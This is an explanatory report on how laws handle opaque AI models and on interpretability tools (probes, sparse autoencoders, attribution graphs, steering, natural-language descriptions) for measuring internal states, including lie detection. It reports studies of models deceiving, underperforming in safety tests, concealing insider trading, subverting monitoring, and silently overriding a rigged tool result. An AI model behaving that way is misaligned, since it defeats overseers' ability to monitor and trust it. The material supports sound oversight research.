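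The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify it in a formal decision with a deadline. The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous year. These powers allow it to investigate particular models but do not set up continuous monitoring. They also require staff who can use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

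The July amendments gave the AI Office a further power over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as with the best-known chatbots. The office can order the operator to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This is the strongest wording on explanation in the Act. But a company can provide only the explanations it has, so if it does not know why its model gave a certain answer, it would probably comply by saying so. If it invents a reason, it risks a fine for misleading the office.

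The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have also signed its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

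The safety chapter offers more to people who test models than to people who try to interpret them. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as requiring signatories to have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or reasonable efforts fail to find a suitable evaluator. The chapter's examples of adequate access include activations, the model's raw scores for each possible token, its chain of thought, and versions with the fewest safeguards. They also include gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in any number inside the model. Because these are only examples, a developer can argue that a given evaluation needs less access.

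The chapter does not require anyone to explain a model from its activations. The evaluation methods it names are mostly behavioural, such as question sets, simulated attacks and studies of whether a model makes novices more dangerous. It lists transparency into the chain of thought among its examples of "emerging" safety measures. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. The code could come to require this without being amended. It calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art, so signatories would have to examine activations if that became the best way to detect some danger.

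### Who bears the cost of not knowing

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with opacity after someone has been harmed. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if it was not careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With an opaque model, the damage is easy to prove, but proving the defect and the causal link may be almost impossible.

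The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble lists machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the preamble, a claimant can establish that the difficulty exists without explaining an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove.

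Suppose a woman with diabetes wears an insulin pump that uses a neural network to set her doses. One night the pump gives her 9 units when her doctor would have given 3. Her blood sugar collapses, and she wakes up in hospital. When she sues the manufacturer, the pump's log and the hospital's records make her claim plausible, so the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the pump was defective.

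Suppose the manufacturer hands over everything, including the network. Her expert can read every weight but can't say why the network produced 9, though he can feed the logged readings into a copy and get 9 again. He then makes 50 small changes to the readings, each within the sensor's normal error, and in 40 cases the dose is at least twice what a doctor would give. The court could reasonably find a defect likely and presume it. It would then also have to presume that the defect caused her injury, because courts must do so when the damage is typical of the defect, and too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar.

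A heart attack that night would be harder, since heart attacks have many causes. If $r_0$ is the risk on an ordinary night and $r_1$ the risk after a triple dose, the share of heart attacks after such doses that would not otherwise have happened is roughly

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

If the risks are 2 and 8 in 10,000, the share is 75 per cent, and a court could call the link likely. If they are 2 and 3 in 10,000, the share is 33 per cent, and the claimant would probably need better evidence. The directive gives no figure for "likely", so courts in different countries may set different thresholds. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that the claimant had also injected insulin by hand.

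In some countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Opacity could make this defence more attractive, because the maker of an opaque model might argue that nobody could have found the error among its weights. The argument should fail in the pump case, because 50 reruns exposed the problem and the manufacturer could have done them before selling the pump. If only a method for reading activations could have revealed a rare failure, the defence might succeed today but fail in ten years, once such methods are better.

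The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it does not help people who are refused a loan or lose a job offer because of an opaque system. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over a wider range of harms when someone was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### American state laws

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, but three states have passed their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. All three focus on the largest developers and on catastrophic risks, so they don't help a person find out why a model treated her badly.

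California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and finds no mechanism for independent verification in either. Officials receive confidential summaries of risk but not the evaluation data behind them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

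They worry most about models that a company uses only internally, which often have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than any customer's version. Both laws explicitly cover such use and require quarterly summaries, but they don't define terms the duties depend on, such as "extensively". Outside users and researchers, who might report problems with a public product, have no access to these models. Officials would need information to know where to look, and under these laws most of it comes from the company.

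Illinois went further on verification. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits bring an outsider into the company, which is valuable, but they can consist of checking records and procedures without anyone recording the model's internal activations.

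One clause in the Californian law comes close to addressing internal states. It lists as a critical safety incident any case where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to report such a case, but the law does not specify how to detect it. A developer that checks for deception only by reading outputs will not find or report deception that the outputs do not show. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, training data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which companies to ask.

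### China's "algorithmic black box"

In China, "algorithmic black box" (*suanfa heixiang*) is a standard phrase in policy documents and the press. It usually refers to complaints that online platforms hide how they rank posts, set prices or assign orders to delivery riders. Most of these complaints are about secrecy, because the platforms know their own rules well enough but don't tell the riders what they are.

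The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, fit that diagnosis. Platforms must tell users that they use such algorithms, publicise the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Where an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the platform must give an explanation and take responsibility. The rules encourage but do not require platforms to make their ranking and selection explainable. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

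The regulator thus learns far more than the public does, but still relies on the company's description of its system. Such a description can be accurate for a formula that ranks riders by distance and rating, but it conveys much less about a large neural network, whose "main mechanism" is the same multiplication and addition whatever the network has learned.

For chatbots, Chinese authorities rely more on results. A 2024 technical document that guides the approval of generative AI services calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. This gives companies a clear target that they can meet with an opaque model. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the score does not show whether those failures share a cause.

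### Could a duty to interpret be enforced?

Legislators dealing with systems that nobody can explain have had to choose between demanding documents, demanding results and moving the burden of proof. The choice affects how much a company gains from understanding its own model. Documentation requirements give it little reason to look inside the model, and sometimes a reason not to, since it may have to report anything alarming it finds. Requirements for results reward understanding only if it improves the score. Liability rules that move the burden of proof give the clearest incentive, because a manufacturer that can show why its model acted as it did may be able to rebut a presumption that would otherwise make it lose the case. But liability applies only after the harm, and it is weakest when a company could not pay for the damage.

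A legislature could instead require developers to interpret their models. A rule that they must explain every output would be easy to enforce, but it would take every large language model off the market. A milder rule might require each developer to use its model's activations to show that the model does not deceive users. Suppose one company defines deception as stating what the model represents as false, trains a probe to detect this and reports 99 per cent accuracy on its own examples. Another company also counts misleading statements that are literally true, and reports 85 per cent. The regulator could not tell whether the first company's higher score came from a better detector, its narrower definition or easier examples. It also could not show a court what a competent developer would have found.

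Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that their field, interpretability, lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success, and that much of its work uses small models and simplified tasks. Requiring a named technique would let an inspector check whether a company had used it, but the technique might be the wrong one. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has called for much more interpretability research, wrote in 2025 that it was not clear what a law on interpretability should require companies to do. As a developer, he has an interest in saying so, but the lack of standards supports his view. The EU had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because standards were late,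 even though those duties concern much more familiar matters, such as record keeping and accuracy.

The case for an eventual duty depends on the limits of what a model's behaviour can reveal. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, or rule out a hidden trigger by testing outputs alone. If not, a law that requires only documents and test results will leave those dangers unexamined, however strictly officials enforce it.

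A narrower duty, to keep a model open to examination, is feasible today. A law could require developers to store each version of the weights they deploy, log inputs in enough detail to rerun an episode, and maintain the software needed to record activations. Developers could do all this without understanding what the activations mean. An inspector could check compliance by choosing a logged episode at random and asking the developer to rerun it.

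## How can a model's internal state be measured?

Suppose an inspector reruns a logged episode and records the activations. If the model is the size of GPT-3 and the episode is 1,000 tokens long, she now has about 1.2 billion numbers. She can use several tools to interpret them. A probe estimates the probability that one property is present, a sparse autoencoder lists the active features, an attribution graph shows the steps behind an output, and the newest methods produce a few paragraphs of English. To find out whether anything these tools detect affects the model's behaviour, she has to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

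One can treat the activations for one token in one layer as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most of these instruments assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the point lies further along the "French" direction when the text is in French. Models seem to represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This would explain why a single activation plays a part in so many unrelated contexts. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that methods built on this assumption perform well, but a model may store some properties in another form, which these methods could miss.

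### Probes

A linear probe takes in the activations $h$ for one token in one layer and outputs the probability that a chosen property is present:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. These weights belong to the probe, and the model's own weights do not change. The score is the weighted sum of the activations plus $b$. The sigmoid converts this score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores become probabilities near 1, and large negative scores become probabilities near 0.

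Suppose a layer had only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the probe had $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.6)$ and $b = -1$. The score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and the probability about 0.67. A real probe does the same arithmetic with thousands of numbers.

To find $w$ and $b$, researchers need labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026), which studies what models know, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the last token. It trains a probe for every layer, then keeps the layer whose probe best separates correct from incorrect answers on a second set of questions. It tests that probe on a third set to get the final result.

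Training starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them after each example or batch of examples. The penalty for an error is $-\log p$ if the property is present and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is absent, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. With a label $y$ of 1 for present and 0 for absent, each correction is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,h, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y - p)$$

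where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the property is present in the example above, $y - p$ is 0.33. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights move to about (1.27, 0.37, −0.58) and $b$ to −0.97, and the probe now gives the same activations a probability of 0.71. After many such corrections, $w$ points in the direction that best separates the two sets of examples.

A probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred training examples by coincidence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by penalising large weights during training. Researchers also have to test the probe on new material. If the same passage appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the passage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore keeps all trials that share a passage in the same set.

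The labels are a harder problem, because they may describe something other than the model's state. A model may represent a correct answer as false, and a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may learn what is true, or what people commonly say, rather than what the model represents as true. AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this among the open problems, along with whether researchers can separate an intent to deceive from truthfulness and whether some probes detect what the model represents a *user* as believing. Even so, in a 2026 call for research proposals, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences described probes trained on labelled examples as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour.

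The logit lens is a simple method that needs no labels. It converts activations from a middle layer into token scores, which the model normally does only after its last layer. The scores show which next token would rank highest if the model stopped at that layer. The method is quick to run, but it can describe a state only as a list of single tokens, so it cannot produce a description such as "expects to be tested".

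### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns from unlabelled activations, often many millions of them. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and can rebuild any activation from only a few of them. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in an activation.

The autoencoder works in two steps. It first encodes the activations $h$ as a list of feature strengths $a$, then uses those strengths to reconstruct $h$ as closely as it can:

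$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + b_d$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

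The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active feature. Designers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Take $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ again, and suppose two features are active. One has the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and a strength of 2, and the other has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 0.5. The reconstruction is (1.6, −0.9, 0.4), with a squared error of 0.18. A third feature with the direction (1, 0, 0) and a strength of 0.4 would cut the error to 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, adding the third feature lowers the total loss from 0.43 to 0.31, so training favours adding it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, adding it raises the loss from 1.43 to 1.47, so training favours leaving it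 out. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, so the list of active features depends partly on that choice. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, compares designs that allow 360 active features per token.

Features have to be labelled after training. In the usual method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a person or another model examines the inputs on which a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. If those inputs all concern poisons, the label might be "poisons". But a feature that responds strongly to poisons may respond weakly to cleaning products or detective novels. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore also show passages on which the feature is only weakly active, along with the tokens it makes more or less likely. They sometimes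 started from labels written by a model but generally found human labels more reliable.

Features often do not match the concepts people want to track. Ameisen and colleagues, who use a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, took twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split "say *during*" into several narrower features. Features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on New York because a more specific feature activates instead. An inspector therefore could not treat an inactive feature labelled "deception" as evidence of honesty.

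The features that a researcher recognises may also account for only a small part of the activations. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, as the model completed sentences with one of two names. The whole autoencoder captured 99.7 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the fifteen features that distinguished the names captured only 31 per cent. A simple probe is usually the better choice for a property that researchers have already defined and labelled, since *Why Linear Interpretability Works* reports that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently outperform probes. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers do not yet know what to look for.

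### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model got from one prompt to one output, which a list of active features does not show. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, researchers first train a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what one part of the network does to them. That part is the second step in each layer, which processes each token's activations separately. The transcoder receives the step's input and learns to reproduce its output using a few active features. Researchers then substitute the transcoder for the original step in every layer, producing a replacement model built from features that they can label.

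The replacement is only a rough copy. The largest one Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct each step by adding the difference between the original's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze attention, the step that moves information between positions, at the values it took on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected copy behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt.

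After these changes, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. The contribution from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect that one unit of it has on the target, which software calculates from the weights. If the source has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If the target's total input is 1.5, that source supplied four-fifths of it. The graph draws each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software deletes the least influential features and arrows, and researchers group similar features by hand. With the default settings, about a tenth of the features remain and account for roughly 80 per cent of what the full graph explained.

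Ameisen and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph had several parallel paths. Some estimated the size of the answer, while another used only the last digits, through a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. That feature promoted answers ending in 5, and together the paths produced 95. Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, when they labelled features from examples of ordinary text, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represented a sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer features, such as those involved in refusing requests.

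Freezing attention leaves a large gap in what the graphs explain. The same model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because the model did so through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

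The correction terms are another gap, because nothing in the graph shows where they came from. Researchers score a graph by the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the words of the prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the share was 61 per cent. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average of about 62 per cent for its best design, though on a different model and prompts. The share can be much lower on unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was a correction term. Regulators would particularly want an explanation in such cases.

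### Correlation and cause

A probe's reading may correlate with a model's behaviour without measuring anything that causes it. The activations may contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect it just as well as information that determines the answer. Similarly, a feature that becomes active whenever a concept appears may have no effect on the output. Attribution graphs come closer to establishing causes because researchers calculate the arrows from the model's weights, but those arrows describe the replacement model, which may compute the same output differently from the original.

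To establish that an internal state affects the output, researchers have to change that state while keeping the input and all earlier computation fixed. Any difference in the output must then result from the change. A model is easier to experiment on than a patient or an economy because researchers can run the same input twice with exactly one difference.

The simplest intervention, called steering, adds a direction to the activations. If $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the new activations are

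$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the three-number example, the researcher could use the probe's own weights as the direction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activations move from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.98, −0.67, 0.01), and the probe's reading rises from 0.67 to 0.91. That rise is guaranteed by arithmetic and proves nothing. The experiment consists in letting the model continue from the altered activations and seeing whether it writes something different.

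Many researchers steer a model by subtracting its average activations on negative examples from its average activations on positive ones and using the resulting direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the probe's direction, which is trained to tell the examples apart. The direction that best separates two sets of examples is not necessarily the one the model uses.

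Researchers can also replace one activation with another, which they call patching. Munigety applied it to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The first step is to run the model on this sentence and save the activations. The second is to run it on the same sentence with different names, inserting a single saved activation from the first run. If $D$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the effect of the inserted activation is

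$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

An $R$ of 0 means that the activation made no difference, and 1 means that it alone restored the original preference. If $D$ is 4 in the original run, 0 with the changed names and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.25. Munigety patched the model's attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, one at a time. One head near the end of the network scored 1.02, and the most important heads were those that earlier researchers had identified for this task.

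The results for features were less clear. Munigety had found features that were strongly active for one name and nearly inactive for others, which suggested that the model relied on them. Switching one off weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 from an average of about 3.7. But with all fifteen switched off, the model still chose correctly on 98 per cent of prompts. The features that distinguished names most sharply also tended to have less effect on the output. One task in one small model is weak evidence about today's systems, but it does show that a strong correlation can make a feature seem more important than it is.

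Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by intervening on the model. In the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits the graph's separate path for last digits. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. More generally, the replacement model responded much as the original did one layer after a change, but the two diverged further with every layer after that. The graphs therefore suggest mechanisms that researchers still have to test on the original model.

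Interventions can also mislead. If a model has two routes to the same answer, blocking either one alone may not change the output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A large enough change to the activations can force them into a state that no real input would produce, and the output may then change only because the model has stopped working properly. Researchers guard against this by adding a random direction of the same size for comparison. An intervention also cannot confirm that a direction has been labelled correctly. If suppressing a "deception" direction makes a model stop lying, the direction might represent deception, or it might represent confidence, and the model might just have begun to hedge. According to AISI, no intervention method has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique.

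### Descriptions in words

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained language models to describe activations in English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls one such model an activation oracle. It takes in activations and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" or "What is the assistant's tone?", and outputs an answer. The oracle starts as a copy of the model being examined. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens, and software adds the recorded activations at the placeholders in an early layer, using the steering formula above with $\alpha = 1$.

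The oracle learns from cases in which the researchers know the answer. In some, the examined model has received instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must answer questions about those instructions from the model's activations. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about texts that people have already classified. A third task is to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations, which requires no labels and can use any text. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Training follows the ordinary procedure for language models. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) has since extended the method to systems that generate images.

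The method assumes that an oracle trained on questions with known answers will also be right when the answers are unknown. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. This shows that it can sometimes recover information absent from the text. However, it answers even when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express doubt. An oracle may also develop blind spots for particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports this in oracles trained on activations from models with secret words.

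A question can also give the answer away. If an inspector asks an oracle whether the model expects a test, it may say yes because the question makes that plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. Their system uses two language models. A verbalizer takes in the activations $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards both for reducing the error

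$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many activations and descriptions. The result is an autoencoder with English in place of the list of feature strengths, so nobody has to label anything afterwards.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the system's error, $L$, with the error from always guessing the average activation. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures only how well the reconstructor can use the text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the statements in a description are true.

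That formula does not require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this less likely by first training both on summaries that another model wrote, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

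The descriptions nevertheless contain many false details. When the model was given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, and give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An inspector can check claims about the text by reading it, but she can't check claims about what the model expects or intends that way, and those are the claims she most needs.

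Interventions can supply some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received a hidden instruction that awarded points for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the points, but the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty. They then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit mentioned only rewards and penalties, so the model is unlikely to have been repeating an inserted word. A similar edit, intended to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

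Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and by briefly rewarding true claims towards the end of training. They also tested whether the descriptions could reveal what had influenced a model's answer. They showed a model thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and the new design made no difference to them. One possible explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an inspector who wants to know whether something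 influenced an answer will often do better to rerun the model without it than to rely on the descriptions.

Researchers combine the instruments. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored the results of software tools. In one test, it had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model stated the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered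 the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

### What each instrument needs

All these instruments require white-box access, but to different degrees. A developer could let an outsider train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations without sharing the weights. Attribution graphs and verbal descriptions normally require the weights too, and interventions require the ability to change activations while the model runs. The European Commission's 2026 rules on access cover all these kinds of access. Outsiders can also practise on models with published weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building attribution graphs of such models. The software, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

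The computation required varies even more. Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training transcoders would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights in 10 chip-hours, and one for a model with 70 billion in 90 chip-hours on a newer chip. For a model with 27 billion weights, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main phase of training their autoencoder on sixteen chips for a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours. The table covers what is needed to set up each instrument, and routine use requires more.

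| Instrument | What it can characterise | Access | Labels | Computation to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A single property, chosen in advance | Recorded activations | Examples with and without the property | Very little once someone has recorded the activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A catalogue of features | Recorded activations, in very large numbers | None for training; people or models name the features afterwards | A large training run for each layer studied |
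| Attribution graph | The mechanism behind one output on one prompt | Weights and activations | None for training; people or models name the features afterwards | Hundreds to thousands of chip-hours for the transcoders, then little for each graph |
| Intervention | Whether a given state affects the output | Ability to change activations during a run | None for the change itself, but finding a direction may require labelled examples | A few extra runs of the model for each test |
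| Activation oracle | Answers to questions that the examiner chooses | Activations, and a copy of the model to retrain | Questions with known answers, plus unlabelled text | Tens of chip-hours |
| Natural language autoencoder | An open-ended description of one activation | Activations, and two copies of the model to retrain | None, apart from model-written summaries at the start | Hundreds of chip-hours for a mid-sized model |

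## How reliable are measurements of internal states?

Researchers have tested probes for lying more thoroughly than most other measurements of a model's internal state. The probes usually do well on lies that resemble their training examples and often fail on other kinds. Nobody can say how well any detector works in the cases that worry regulators most, such as a model that deliberately hides its aims, because there is no independent way to establish what a model believes or intends.

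### Detecting lies with probes

The best-known result comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo ran Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, on short factual statements, instructing it to play an honest character in some cases and a dishonest one in others. They trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received, then tested the probe on quite different behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

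Apollo's probe flagged a reply as deceptive if its score exceeded a threshold that only 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies were supposed to exceed. At that threshold, it caught at least 96 per cent of the deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure at AISI only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens rather than whole replies. When they corrected the mistake, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. Apollo had warned that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

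Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. But a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when the threshold is strict. Suppose it scores 100 lies and 100 honest replies. Two of the honest replies outscore the same 80 lies, and the other 98 score below every lie. Only 160 of the 10,000 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.984. But an inspector who accepts only one false alarm must set the threshold so high that the detector catches only 20 of the 100 lies.

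*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive episodes at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, while the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. The probe therefore did not measure the internal state of the model that made the false claims, so a good score can come from clues in the text.

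### Lies unlike the training examples

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in late 2025, contains lies that differ in subject and in the model's reason for lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's sets, using a model from the French company Mistral. In one set, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it. In the other two, which cover dangerous subjects, the model either picks a wrong answer or denies having knowledge that it has.

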